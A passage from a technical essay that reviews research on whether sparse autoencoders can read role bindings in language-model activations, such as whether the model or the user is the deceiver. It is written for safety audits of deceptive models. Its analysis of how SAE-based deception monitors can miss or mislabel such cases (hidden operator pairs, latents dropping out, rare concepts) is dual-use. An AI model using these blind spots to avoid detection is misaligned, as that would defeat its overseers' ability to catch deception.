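and there can be a direction for every ordered pair of concepts, up to $m^2$ in all. With 10,000 concepts, adding the vectors gives 20,000 directions and multiplying them gives 100 million, about three times the size of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. More directions are also active at once. If $x$ and $y$ each contain ten concepts, the sum has 20 terms and the product has 100.

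Wattenberg and Viégas suspect something similar explains the narrow latents in an early Anthropic dictionary. It had one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but they found none for English prepositions in general. They also expect some pairs, such as "inspiring" with "architecture", to be too rare in the training data for a dictionary to find.

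The figure $m^2$ applies when any concept can combine with any other, as adjectives do with nouns. Binding $m$ fillers to a fixed set of $n$ roles creates only $nm$ directions, whether the binding uses tensors or matrices. If the only roles are agent and patient, that is $2m$ directions.

### Tags without fixed meanings

A dictionary might not learn anything useful from shared identifiers, the matching tags that link tokens such as *Alice* and *France*. If the network chose new random tags for every text, no tag would recur often enough for the dictionary to learn a latent for it. Wattenberg and Viégas raise this possibility because the only structure then known among the tags was distance. Feng and Steinhardt had made new tags from weighted combinations of existing ones, and many of these also worked. The model answered reliably when two tags were far apart, but its accuracy fell to near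 50%, the level expected from guessing, when they were close together.

An SAE could reconstruct even random tags. If all the tags lie in a plane, four latents are enough to reconstruct any of them perfectly, one for each direction (positive and negative) along two axes. But each latent would fire on about half of all tags, whatever the tags were attached to, so a low reconstruction error would not show whether the latents are readable.

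Real tags seem to be less arbitrary. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps succeeded using averages over hundreds of texts, and those averages would be useless if each text had its own random tags. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traces the tags to a small subspace that mainly encodes the order in which things appear, and changing an activation within that subspace changes what the model binds together. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), other researchers found such ordering tags in Llama-3-70B, where the tags link a character, an object and the object's state when the model tracks what the character believes. Texts always have a first and a second item, so an SAE could well learn latents for *first* and *second*.

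These latents would still not show who deceives whom. Suppose that in one text the model deceives the tester and then the user helps the developer, while in another the user deceives the tester and then the model helps the developer. The token *deceives* has the latents *deceives* and *first* in both texts. The token *model* has the latents *model* and *first* when the model deceives, and *model* and *second* when it helps. A dictionary that reads one activation at a time can't learn a latent for the model as deceiver from either token, however large the dictionary is, unless the network also combines the information from both tokens at another token, such as the full stop.

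### A fixed direction for each pair

Tensor products don't have this problem. The vector $e(f, r) = W(f \otimes r)$ for a filler in a role is the same in every sentence, and an activation is a sum of such vectors plus a constant. The network has already done the multiplication, so the SAE receives an ordinary sum of directions, each representing a filler-role pair. A large enough dictionary can therefore hold a latent for every pair. An SAE's failure to show a binding would then be due to its size or training, not to composition itself.

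Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, built dictionaries of this kind without training them. They fitted the tensor product formula to a model's activations and calculated the autoencoder's weights from the fit. The latent for filler $f_\star$ in role $r_j$ comes from three steps:

1. Recover the table. The activation is $h = W\,\mathrm{vec}(T) + b$, where $\mathrm{vec}(T)$ is the table $T$ written out as one long list. Multiplying $h - b$ by $W^{+}$, an approximate inverse of $W$, gives an estimate $\hat{T}$.
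2. Unbind the role. Multiplying $\hat{T}$ by the role's dual vector $u_j$ gives an estimate of the filler in that role.
3. Compare that estimate with $f_\star$ by taking the inner product, $f_\star^{\top} \hat{T} u_j$.

All three steps are linear, so they combine into one encoder direction and one constant:

$$d = (W^{+})^{\top}(u_j \otimes f_\star), \qquad c = -\,d \cdot b, \qquad \text{latent} = \mathrm{ReLU}(d \cdot h + c)$$

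Zhang and McCoy's decoder is an approximate inverse of the matrix of all the encoder directions. In the earlier example with two fillers and two roles, if $W$ changes nothing and $b$ is zero, each latent takes its value from one cell of the table. The latent for the model as agent takes its value from the top left cell, which is 1 for "the model deceives the user" and 0 for "the user deceives the model".

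Zhang and McCoy's test sentences all had the form "the linguist will help the chef". They used 77 occupations as subjects and objects, and five verbs (*see*, *help*, *visit*, *teach* and *call*), for a total of $77^2 \times 5 = 29{,}645$ sentences. Their constructed autoencoders had 159 latents: one for each noun as subject, one for each noun as object, and one for each verb. They built these autoencoders for three language models, using the final-layer activation at the full stop, and for three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

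They compared these autoencoders with two kinds of trained autoencoder. A supervised SAE had the same 159 latents and learned from labels which words were in which roles. A TopK SAE learned without labels and had between 1,024 and 4,096 latents, and they matched each latent to the concept it tracked best. *Quality* is the chance, averaged over latents, that a latent fires more strongly on a random sentence that contains its concept than on one that doesn't, so guessing would score 50%.

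| Model | Constructed, $R^2$ | Constructed, quality | Supervised, quality | TopK, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.93 | 99.77% | 99.99% | 72.52% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.97 | 99.98% | 97.26% | 92.63% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.92 | 99.53% | 99.40% | 80.84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 94.92% | 99.78% | 94.11% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.98 | 99.32% | 99.85% | 93.97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.98 | 99.92% | 99.45% | 97.94% |

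The constructed autoencoders accounted for 96% of the variance in the activations on average ($R^2 = 0.96$), compared with 98% for each of the trained kinds. The 96% probably overstates how much the pairs of words and roles explain. The tensor product formula, which uses only the three words and their roles, accounted for 64 to 74% of the variance in the three language models. An autoencoder receives the activation as input, and its latents take graded values, which can carry information that the three words don't determine.

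Quality is better evidence that the pairs are readable, but it is lenient for rare concepts. Each noun is the subject of about 39 of the 2,966 test sentences. If a latent's quality is 99%, an average sentence with the right subject still ranks below about 29 sentences with the wrong one. An auditor looking for a concept that occurs once in a million sentences would need a far better ranking.

It is also unclear how sparse the constructed autoencoders are, because Zhang and McCoy don't report how many latents were active at once. The last step compares fillers by inner product, with no threshold or penalty, so the latent for an actor as subject will fire somewhat for any subject with a similar vector. The result is stronger evidence that a linear encoder can read each pair than that a few active latents describe each sentence.

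The same method could supply latents for pairs that are missing from the data. In a separate test on the three embedding models, Zhang and McCoy left out every sentence with one of seven nouns as subject or one of seven other nouns as object. The fitted formula explained 95% of the variance in the withheld sentences, compared with 97% in ordinary test sentences. They didn't build autoencoders from these fits, but the method needs only $W$, $b$, the filler vector and the role's dual vector, all of which the fit provides.

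### How large the dictionary has to be

With pair latents, a dictionary needs only 159 latents to cover 29,645 sentences. Adding a 78th occupation would require two more latents and allow 775 more sentences.

If a subject or an object could itself be a sentence of the same kind, one level of nesting would add six roles, such as *subject of the object* and *verb of the subject*, and raise the total from 159 latents to 477. Each further level would add twice as many roles as the one before. (If only objects could be sentences, each level would add 159 latents.) The number of possible sentences rises much faster, from 29,645 to about 4.4 billion with one level of nesting.

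For a full vocabulary, there are soon too many pair latents for a dictionary to hold. In the earlier example, 50,000 words in 100 roles made 5 million pairs, which would fit in a dictionary of 34 million latents. If every role could contain a clause with 100 roles of its own, the inner clauses would add 500 million pairs. Most of those pairs would never occur, so this is an upper limit. But the roles that worked best for GPT-OSS were already numerous without such nesting.

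Making the dictionary larger might not produce pair latents either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the optimal solutions to dictionary learning when the penalty depends on the latents' total strength. As with *dogs jump*, this penalty favours one latent for a whole combination over separate latents for its parts. If there are at least as many latents as data points, one optimal solution gives each data point its own latent. A dictionary with 29,645 latents could therefore store whole sentences instead of pairs.

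*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. It limits the number of active latents instead of their total strength, and proves that with suitable sparsity, a dictionary too small for all of a network's features will still recover the most common ones, and will recover more as it grows. If pairs are the features, common pairs should get latents first.

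They also prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations with fewer active latents, if the strengths of the features vary freely enough. This rules out storing whole sentences, because a finite dictionary can't have a latent for each of infinitely many mixtures. Their proof doesn't cover a set like Zhang and McCoy's if each pair is either present or absent, since there are then only 29,645 mixtures.

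Experiments on two large embedding models give the hopeful view some support. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and found that about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. Runaway splitting would have left fewer matches. But the comparison included directions of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of the matched directions stood for filler-role pairs.

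### Related latents that look unrelated

Even a dictionary with a latent for every pair can conceal what the pairs share. The inner product of two tensor products is

$$(f \otimes r) \cdot (f' \otimes r') = (f \cdot f')\,(r \cdot r')$$

If the roles *agent* and *patient* are perpendicular, then $r \cdot r'$ is zero, and the directions for *model as agent* and *model as patient* are perpendicular too, although they have the same filler. By this measure they are no more alike than *model as agent* and *user as patient*. An auditor who searched for latents similar to a known one for the model as agent would not find the one for the model as patient. (The map $W$ can change these angles, but nothing guarantees that it makes related pairs look related.)

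A third latent, *model*, that fires on the model in any role would reveal the connection. But in an optimal dictionary of the kind Dorrell studies, no latent can fire only when another does, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. *Model as agent* fires only when *model* does, so the dictionary can't contain both. Peng and colleagues, however, predict that large dictionaries with suitable sparsity can hold general and specific latents together. They tested this on word prefixes, places and species, and recovery at every level was best in their two largest dictionary sizes.

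Both theories concern general features that the network adds to its activations. A pure tensor product with perpendicular roles adds no general vector for *model*. A linear probe could still detect *model* in either role by adding up the cells in the *model* row of the table, but an SAE's decoder has no shared vector to learn.

The shared parts are visible in how the latents relate to each other. In the scheme $z = x + Ay$, the same matrix $A$ maps every concept's direction to its echo. Wattenberg and Viégas propose looking for a single linear map that pairs up many latents in this way. The map would have to work on latents that weren't used to fit it, because in a 4,000-dimensional space some matrix will send any 4,000 linearly independent directions to any chosen targets.

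Lee and colleagues found a similar regularity on the Othello board, where combining the vectors for squares and contents gave nearly the same directions as separately trained linear probes. They ask whether some SAE latents might also be such combinations.

### A pair that leaves no error

A missing latent usually leaves a reconstruction error, which an auditor could at least notice. But for some choices of vectors there is no error, as in the following constructed example.

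As before, let *model* be (1, 0) and *user* be (0, 1), with *agent* as (1, 0) and *patient* as (0, 1). Add a third filler, the *operator* (the company that deploys the model), with the vector (1, 1). Then

$$\text{operator}\otimes\text{agent} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \text{model}\otimes\text{agent} + \text{user}\otimes\text{agent}$$

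Suppose that operators rarely appear as agents in the training data, and the dictionary has latents only for the model and the user in each role. For "the operator deceives the user", the dictionary activates *model as agent*, *user as agent* and *user as patient*, each at strength 1, and reconstructs the activation perfectly. An auditor would read that the model and the user are deceiving the user. If the operator's vector had instead been perpendicular to the model's and the user's, say (0, 0, 1) in a space with one more dimension, the same dictionary would have left an error of length one.

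The SAE's training objective does little to correct this. A separate latent for the operator as agent would not reduce the reconstruction error, which is already zero. Under the original sparsity penalty, it would lower the penalty for this part of the sentence from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, but only in the rare sentences where an operator is the agent. A different latent could easily lower the total penalty more if it took that place in the dictionary. In a TopK SAE that allows at least three active latents, the separate latent wouldn't improve the objective at all.

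The network could still use the concept. Adding the two numbers in the agent column gives 1 for the model or the user alone and 2 for the operator, so a unit that fires above 1.5 would detect the operator. A linear probe trained with labels could do the same. Both work only if the model and the user never act together. Their joint action would produce the same vector as the operator, and neither the network nor any other method could distinguish the two cases from that activation alone.

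Peng and colleagues' theorems assume that no small set of directions can cancel out. That excludes cases like this one, where subtracting the other two directions from the operator's direction as agent gives exactly zero. Such coincidences should be uncommon if filler vectors are spread randomly over hundreds of dimensions. Many fillers would still be weighted sums of others, but each sum would typically involve hundreds of fillers, some with negative weights, which an SAE can't use. In Zhang and McCoy's fits, the filler vectors had at least 128 dimensions for only 82 words, so no word's vector had to be a weighted sum of the others.

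Some vectors could line up because their meanings are related, not by coincidence, but this might be harmless. If the vector for *queen* is the sum of the vectors for royalty and being female, then latents for *royalty as agent* and *female as agent* correctly describe a queen's action. The operator example is dangerous because the labels of the two active latents misidentify who is acting.

Within a single activation, then, a composed pair remains linearly detectable, except in special geometries that can conceal it. Composition also increases the number of latents a dictionary needs and hides the parts those latents have in common.

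## What trained sparse autoencoders do with combinations, and what they leave out

Even if a network gives every filler-role pair its own direction, training an SAE may not produce a latent for each pair. The argument's second premise, that SAEs fail to recover bindings, is therefore a claim about trained dictionaries. Researchers have begun to test how trained dictionaries treat combinations of concepts, but mostly with colours, adjectives and facts, and seldom with roles.

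### Why one latent can replace two

Suppose a network represents a red circle as the sum of perpendicular *red* and *circle* vectors of length one. As with *dogs jump*, the original sparsity penalty is lower with a single latent for the combination ($\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41) than with separate latents for *red* and *circle* (2). A penalty on the number of active latents is also lower, since one latent fires instead of two.

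Representing every pairing of thirty colours and thirty shapes takes 900 combined latents, compared with 60 separate ones, so larger dictionaries have room for more combined latents. A combined latent also works well only if the strengths of *red* and *circle* rise and fall together, because its direction fixes the ratio between them.

In 2024, researchers tested this with a toy network that had four features, in effect two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape, with strengths drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network had to store the four features in two numbers, and it learned to put the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. Nearly all the SAEs they trained on these two numbers learned the diagonals, one for each combination of colour and shape. Adding a loss term to discourage latents from pointing in similar directions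 didn't help.

It is debatable whether the SAEs were wrong. The activations fill a square evenly, and the SAEs had no information about which directions the researchers regarded as the true features. But the sparsity penalty favours the diagonal latents that the SAEs found. If the colour has strength $a$ and the shape has strength $b$, the penalty for latents along the axes is $a + b$, which averages 1, and the penalty for latents along the diagonals is $\sqrt{2}\,\max(a,b)$, which averages about 0.94.

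Another experiment used a mixture in which three-quarters of the inputs had only one feature. The axes then have a lower penalty than the diagonals, about 0.63 compared with 0.77. The SAEs recovered the original features more often but still not reliably, so training sometimes misses the solution even when the penalty favours it.

Whether an auditor can infer from a *red circle* latent that the circle is the red thing depends on the network. If the network only adds its features, a red circle beside a blue square gives *red + circle + blue + square*. Latents for *red circle* and *blue square* reconstruct this sum perfectly, but so do latents for *red square* and *blue circle*. The activation has an inner product of $\sqrt{2}$ with each of the four latents' directions, so an encoder that used those directions would activate all four.

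A latent that merges *user* with *deceives* would fire whether the user was the deceiver or the deceived. The sparsity penalty merges concepts that often occur together, but merging them does not bind a filler to a role. A merged latent can show who did what only if the network has already done the binding, for example with a direction for *user as agent*.

### Taking latents apart

Real dictionaries seem to contain merged latents too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. It compares eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. It also uses two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

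They first moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma), adding the latent usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions. Such latents carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the 768-latent dictionary had nothing like it. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match.

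Adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE usually made reconstruction worse if the smaller SAE already had a close match, because it then counted the same information twice. These latents did work as replacements for the ones they matched. Some resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as *blue square* would resemble both *blue* and *square*.

Leask and colleagues took these latents apart by training a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of about four to describe each of the 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with E. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

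The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving much of each latent unexplained. The experiment also doesn't show whether the SAE merged separate features or the network has a single Einstein feature that lies close to its features for scientists and Germans. Either way, the breakdown is another unordered list. If a dictionary had a latent for "the user deceives the model", breaking it down into *user*, *deceives* and *model* would lose the information about who deceives whom, which made the latent useful.

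### Combinations that were missing from training

A dictionary fitted to familiar combinations of concepts may handle new ones badly. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this with artificial activations made from known concept directions. For example, the training data might pair concept A with B and B with C, while the test data paired A with C. The SAEs recovered the concepts less well in the new combinations.

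The failure could come from the SAE's encoder or from its learned dictionary of directions. The encoder estimates which latents are active in a single pass, using patterns from its training data. A slower method searches separately for a few latents that reconstruct each activation. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this search with the true directions, it recovered the new combinations almost perfectly. With the SAE's own directions it still fell short, because many of them were substantially wrong. In these experiments the main problem was the dictionary, which a better encoder alone could not fix.

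This experiment tests new sets of concepts, not new arrangements of the same set. But if pairs such as *model as agent* have their own directions, the result applies to them too. An SAE could learn poor directions for pairs that always occurred with the same other pairs, and then misidentify them in a sentence that combined them differently.

### Adding an adjective

If latents behaved like items on a list, adding a concept to a sentence would add latents and leave the others active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns. They gave a language model sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel" and recorded which latents were active at the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for *shovel* should stay active.

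Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20 to 60% of the noun's original latents. The share rose with the number of adjectives, and often with layer depth. The pattern was similar across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and several kinds of SAE. In a toy model with 70 known features, by contrast, large enough SAEs came close to the ideal, in which two features together activate the latents that each would activate alone.

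Bolik and colleagues looked for the cause in three ways:

- They ran the same SAE on earlier layers. In the middle of the network, about 60% of the lost latents had been active there, usually at the noun itself. The network may have used the information and moved on.
- They checked how far below the activation threshold the lost latents had fallen. Of those active earlier, about 80% were near zero at the noun, which suggests that their signal had faded and that nothing was actively suppressing them.
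- They tried SAEs whose design reduces absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one. These lost latents at similar rates, so absorption is probably not the main cause. They also judged interference between overlapping directions too weak to explain the losses.

Some of the losses may be correct. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes right after the article, and a latent for that position should switch off when *yellow* comes between them. The rates also count all latents equally, so they don't show how often the most important one, the latent for *shovel*, disappears. Automatically written descriptions were slightly less accurate for the lost latents than for those that stayed on, so the latents an auditor understands best may be a little more stable than average.

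Still, the result is a problem for simple monitoring rules. An alarm that requires latents for *model*, *deceives* and *user* to all be active could fail because extra detail in the sentence switches one off. If each latent had an independent 30% chance of dropping out, the alarm would miss about two-thirds of cases. Bolik and colleagues tested only adjectives, not swapped roles, so their experiment is evidence that added context can change which latents are active, but not that SAEs lose bindings.

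### Adding up the effects on behaviour

The effects of latents can also interact. Because later layers are not linear, the effect of removing two latents together may differ from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures how often this happens.

For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token. They subtracted different subsets of these latents' contributions from the activation, left everything else in place, and measured the result, such as how strongly the model preferred the correct next word. They tried 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets per prompt. They used 256 of these to fit a formula in which each latent has a fixed effect $\theta_i$,

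$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

where $S$ is the set of latents left in and $g(S)$ is the measured behaviour. The other 128 subsets showed how much of the variation the formula failed to predict.

They did this for six behaviours in each of three models, with these results:

| Experiment | Share of variation that separate effects don't explain |
|---|---|
| One later layer in each model, 18 settings | 0.015 to 0.08 |
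| Earliest layer tested in each model | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Adding 16 steering directions across several layers | 0.64 |

In the later layers, the latents' separate effects explained at least 92% of the variation in a typical prompt. Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 settings. The SAE's directions also mattered. When Ma and colleagues replaced them with random directions that spanned the same space and had the same total, the unexplained share of the variation rose in every setting, for instance from 0.02 to 0.12 for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B.

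The steering experiment added directions to the model instead of removing existing contributions, and measured accuracy on an exam-style benchmark. The effects of individual latents poorly predicted the effect of turning up several at once, and adding terms for pairs still left 39% of the variation unexplained.

A small unexplained share can still hide an important interaction. Suppose a behaviour occurs only if two latents are both present. A formula that adds a separate effect for each latent predicts −¼ when neither is present, ¼ when one is and ¾ when both are. It is always off by ¼, so it leaves only a third of the variation unexplained, although the behaviour depends entirely on the combination. The values of up to 0.32 in the early layers are therefore not small. The reported figures are also medians over prompts, so they would not reveal an interaction that matters in one prompt out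 of a thousand.

One of the six tasks requires tracking who did what. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The unexplained share for this task was 0.13 to 0.23 in the early layers and 0.015 to 0.04 in the later ones. By the later layers, the model had probably worked out the answer and stored it as a name. Someone reading the active latents there might find *Mary* but no record of the roles that led to that answer. The binding could also be in the parts of the activation that the experiment left alone, or at other tokens. Additive effects therefore don't show whether the latents represent bindings.

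### The argument from holism

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026) questions whether latents should count as parts of a meaning. Grindrod defends the view that language models treat meaning holistically, with a word's meaning consisting in its relations to other words. On this view, *king* means what it does because of how close it is to words such as *queen* and *prince*. The success of SAEs seems to support the rival view that the meaning of *king* is built from features such as *royal* and *masculine*.

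One argument for the rival view is that an SAE rebuilds activations by adding up features, so the features must be parts of what the activations mean. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical and could be used to put together other words. Features that add up to an activation need not be parts of its meaning, just as words that share a strip need not share any meaning.

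Grindrod then looks at actual features. Four stood out for the word *growing* in a sentence from *Moby Dick*: forms of *grow*, words ending in *-ing*, a context in which first-person words are likely, and verbs for the body. The first accounts for most of the word's meaning but is hardly simpler than the word itself. A random sample of 25 features from Gemma 2 2B included salt, roofs and air conditioning, which are also unlikely building blocks for other meanings. He concludes that features are part of the same network of similarities as words, rather than more basic units that make up word meanings.

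The strips show that low reconstruction error isn't enough to establish that an SAE has found a network's concepts. But the analogy leaves out causal effects. A strip has no consistent effect on a reader, whereas adding a feature's direction to an activation often changes what a model writes in a predictable way, as Grindrod accepts. When McCoy and colleagues replaced the vector for one filler-role pair with another, the model usually behaved as if that part of the sentence had changed. If parts recur and have consistent effects, there is more reason to think they belong to what the network represents than the analogy with strips of paper suggests.

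The sample of features is weaker evidence because it is tiny. Also, an SAE's sparsity penalty can make it learn narrow latents even if the network has broader features, as Grindrod himself mentions. He sets aside the meta-SAE experiment as preliminary because it covers just two SAEs, but Leask and colleagues compared ten SAEs from two language models.

Even if holism is right about words, it doesn't explain how a neural network represents who deceives whom. The similarities Grindrod describes are symmetric, so *model* is as close to *user* as *user* is to *model*. But a model deceiving a user is different from a user deceiving a model, so holists also need an account of binding.

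### What the reconstruction error contains

The failures so far concern the latents that an SAE has. Bindings might also be in the part of an activation that it fails to rebuild. Engels and colleagues studied this error in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

This linear prediction accounted for 15 to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and for about half of it overall. A missing latent would produce linearly predictable error. If the network has a feature with direction $v$, perpendicular to all the others, and the dictionary lacks it, the error contains $a\,v$, where $a$ is the feature's strength. Multiplying the activation by the matrix $vv^{\top}$ gives exactly this term. The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, presumably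 because larger dictionaries had learned more of the features that smaller ones missed.

The rest, which they call nonlinear error, behaved differently. In the middle layers it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. To explain this, Engels and colleagues divide the error into three parts. Suppose that the network has $n$ features, the SAE has learned approximate versions of the first $m$, and the activation also contains something, $D(x)$, that isn't a short sum of directions. Then

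$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} a_i v_i \;+\; D(x) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} (a_i v_i - f_i d_i)$$

The first sum is the missing features. $D(x)$ could be noise, or features in a form that no small set of directions can capture. The last sum is error the SAE introduces by getting the strengths or directions of its latents slightly wrong. This error is not a linear function of the activation, because the encoder switches latents on and off.

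Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear error consists mostly of what the SAE introduces. They tested their reasoning on artificial activations by adding known amounts of noise. Noise added to the SAE's output showed up mainly as nonlinear error, and the amount added correlated strongly with the amount estimated (0.90). Noise added to the activation, standing in for $D(x)$, correlated only weakly with the nonlinear error (0.14). The separation is imperfect, so the nonlinear error could also contain some of $D(x)$.

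Other tests suggest that few ordinary features are left in the nonlinear error. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Using a slower search to choose the active latents reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and barely changed the nonlinear error. Restoring the nonlinear error still improved the language model's predictions, by about as much as the error's size would suggest.

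The size of the nonlinear error is a poor measure of how many bindings an SAE has missed. Although tensor products multiply fillers by roles, a fixed pair of filler and role is just another direction in the activation. If the dictionary lacks that direction, the loss should mostly appear in the linear part of the error, along with other missing features. Some bindings leave no error at all, as when latents for the model and the user together rebuild the vector for an operator.

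Engels and colleagues cite work on small recurrent networks that store sequences in "onion-like" representations, which no linear subspace contains. If a language model recorded who did what in this way, the information would be part of $D(x)$ and a larger dictionary wouldn't recover it. However, the recurrent networks learned artificial tasks, and in the experiments on language models, sums of fixed pair vectors fit the bindings well.

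### Curved features

A concept may occupy a manifold (a smooth shape such as a curve or surface) instead of a line, which could also explain much of this evidence. The days of the week, for instance, form a ring in several language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar shapes for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually.

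An SAE can describe a ring in two ways. It can use a small, fixed group of latents whose combinations reach every point, such as four pointing up, down, left and right, but none of these has a clear meaning alone. It can also tile the ring, with one latent for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on. Tiling takes more latents and makes each one readable, but it hides that they belong together.

Trained SAEs usually did something in between, which Bhalla and colleagues call *dilution*. Many heavily overlapping latents, some narrow and some broad, covered the same shape. In a test with known shapes in a 128-dimensional space, a compact group of latents captured each shape best when about four latents were active at once. With fewer active, the SAE split the shapes among unrelated latents, and with many more, it used redundant ones.

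This could explain several of the earlier findings without any binding. A larger dictionary can cut a shape into smaller tiles, which would look like latents splitting. Two training runs can tile the same ring differently, producing different dictionaries. An adjective such as *large* might move *shovel* along a surface that represents size, switching one tile off and the next one on. The lost latents would then fade to near zero, as Bolik and colleagues observed, while the network kept all its information about shovels.

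But curved features can't replace binding. In the model that Bhalla and colleagues analyse, the activation is still a sum of points, one from each shape. The order of the points doesn't affect the sum, so the two sentences about deception would still have identical activations. Curved features and binding are also compatible. If the role *agent* has its own matrix $M_{\text{agent}}$, then binding a ring of fillers to that role produces another ring. An SAE might tile both rings without showing that each is a single shape or that they are copies of each other.

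Different experiments would distinguish the two explanations. Researchers can look for a curve by varying a single quantity, such as temperature, and checking whether different latents activate in sequence. Looking for a missing binding requires keeping the words the same while swapping their roles, then checking whether the active latents change in a way that identifies the roles.

Of the experiments on trained SAEs described so far, Zhang and McCoy's comes closest to this. But their quality scores compare sentences that contain a noun in the right role with all other sentences, and only one in 77 of those others has the same noun in the wrong role. A latent that fired equally on *linguist* in either role would score about 99.4%, so the scores can't show whether their TopK SAEs had separated subjects from objects. Comparing each sentence only with its reversal (for example, "the linguist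 will help the chef" with "the chef will help the linguist") would lower that latent's score to 50%.

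## Rare combinations and the amount of data needed

A dictionary can lack a latent for "the model deceives the user" simply because such deception hardly ever appears in its training text, just as it can lack one for the name of an obscure toxin. To find out what composition adds to the problem, we need to know how rare a concept can be before an SAE misses it, and whether having common parts makes a concept more or less likely to be missed.

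### How common a concept has to be

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe training as sharing out a limited number of latents. In their simplest case, every feature is either on or off and has its own perpendicular direction. Suppose that feature $i$ is on in a fraction $p_i$ of activations. Without a latent for it, the SAE pays a reconstruction error of 1 each time. With a latent, it pays only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

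$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

and a dictionary of $N$ latents does best by covering the $N$ most frequent features. The formula takes no account of how dangerous a feature is.

Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affected whether their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had a latent for it. They gave the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. A language model described each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. To estimate how common each concept was, they searched for its name in text similar to the training data.

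Common concepts almost always had a latent, and very rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having one at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once on a sample of ten million tokens. This gives roughly the following thresholds:

| Latents | Dead | Live | Even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | Once in 1 million tokens |
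| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the amount of training text would also have to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training computation is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of text, so 83 times as many latents and 83 times as much text would take about 7,000 times as much computation.

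The rule comes from single words with one main meaning, and it may not hold for relations. It also can't distinguish between two possible causes of a missing latent, because the SAEs and Claude were trained on similar text. A rare concept may lack a latent because the SAE's training data contained few examples of it, or because Claude represents it poorly. In at least one case, the dictionary missed some of what Claude had learned. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

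Templeton and colleagues add that a concept without its own latent may still be readable from several other latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. This works because both describe the same city. Latents for *model*, *deceives* and *user* would not identify in the same way whether the model or the user is the deceiver.

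In Anthropic's notes for July 2024, Olah suggests that most of a model's features could be too rare to find with any dictionary. These could include features for obscure places and people, and features that help a model reproduce memorized text. He thinks it may be effectively impossible to find features below some frequency without large gains in efficiency, and he leaves open whether those gains will come.

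Olah also calls rare features less important because they are uncommon. That is reasonable when explaining a model's average behaviour, but less so for safety. If a service processed a hundred billion tokens a day, a concept that occurs once in a hundred million tokens would appear about a thousand times a day.

### Dictionaries since 2024

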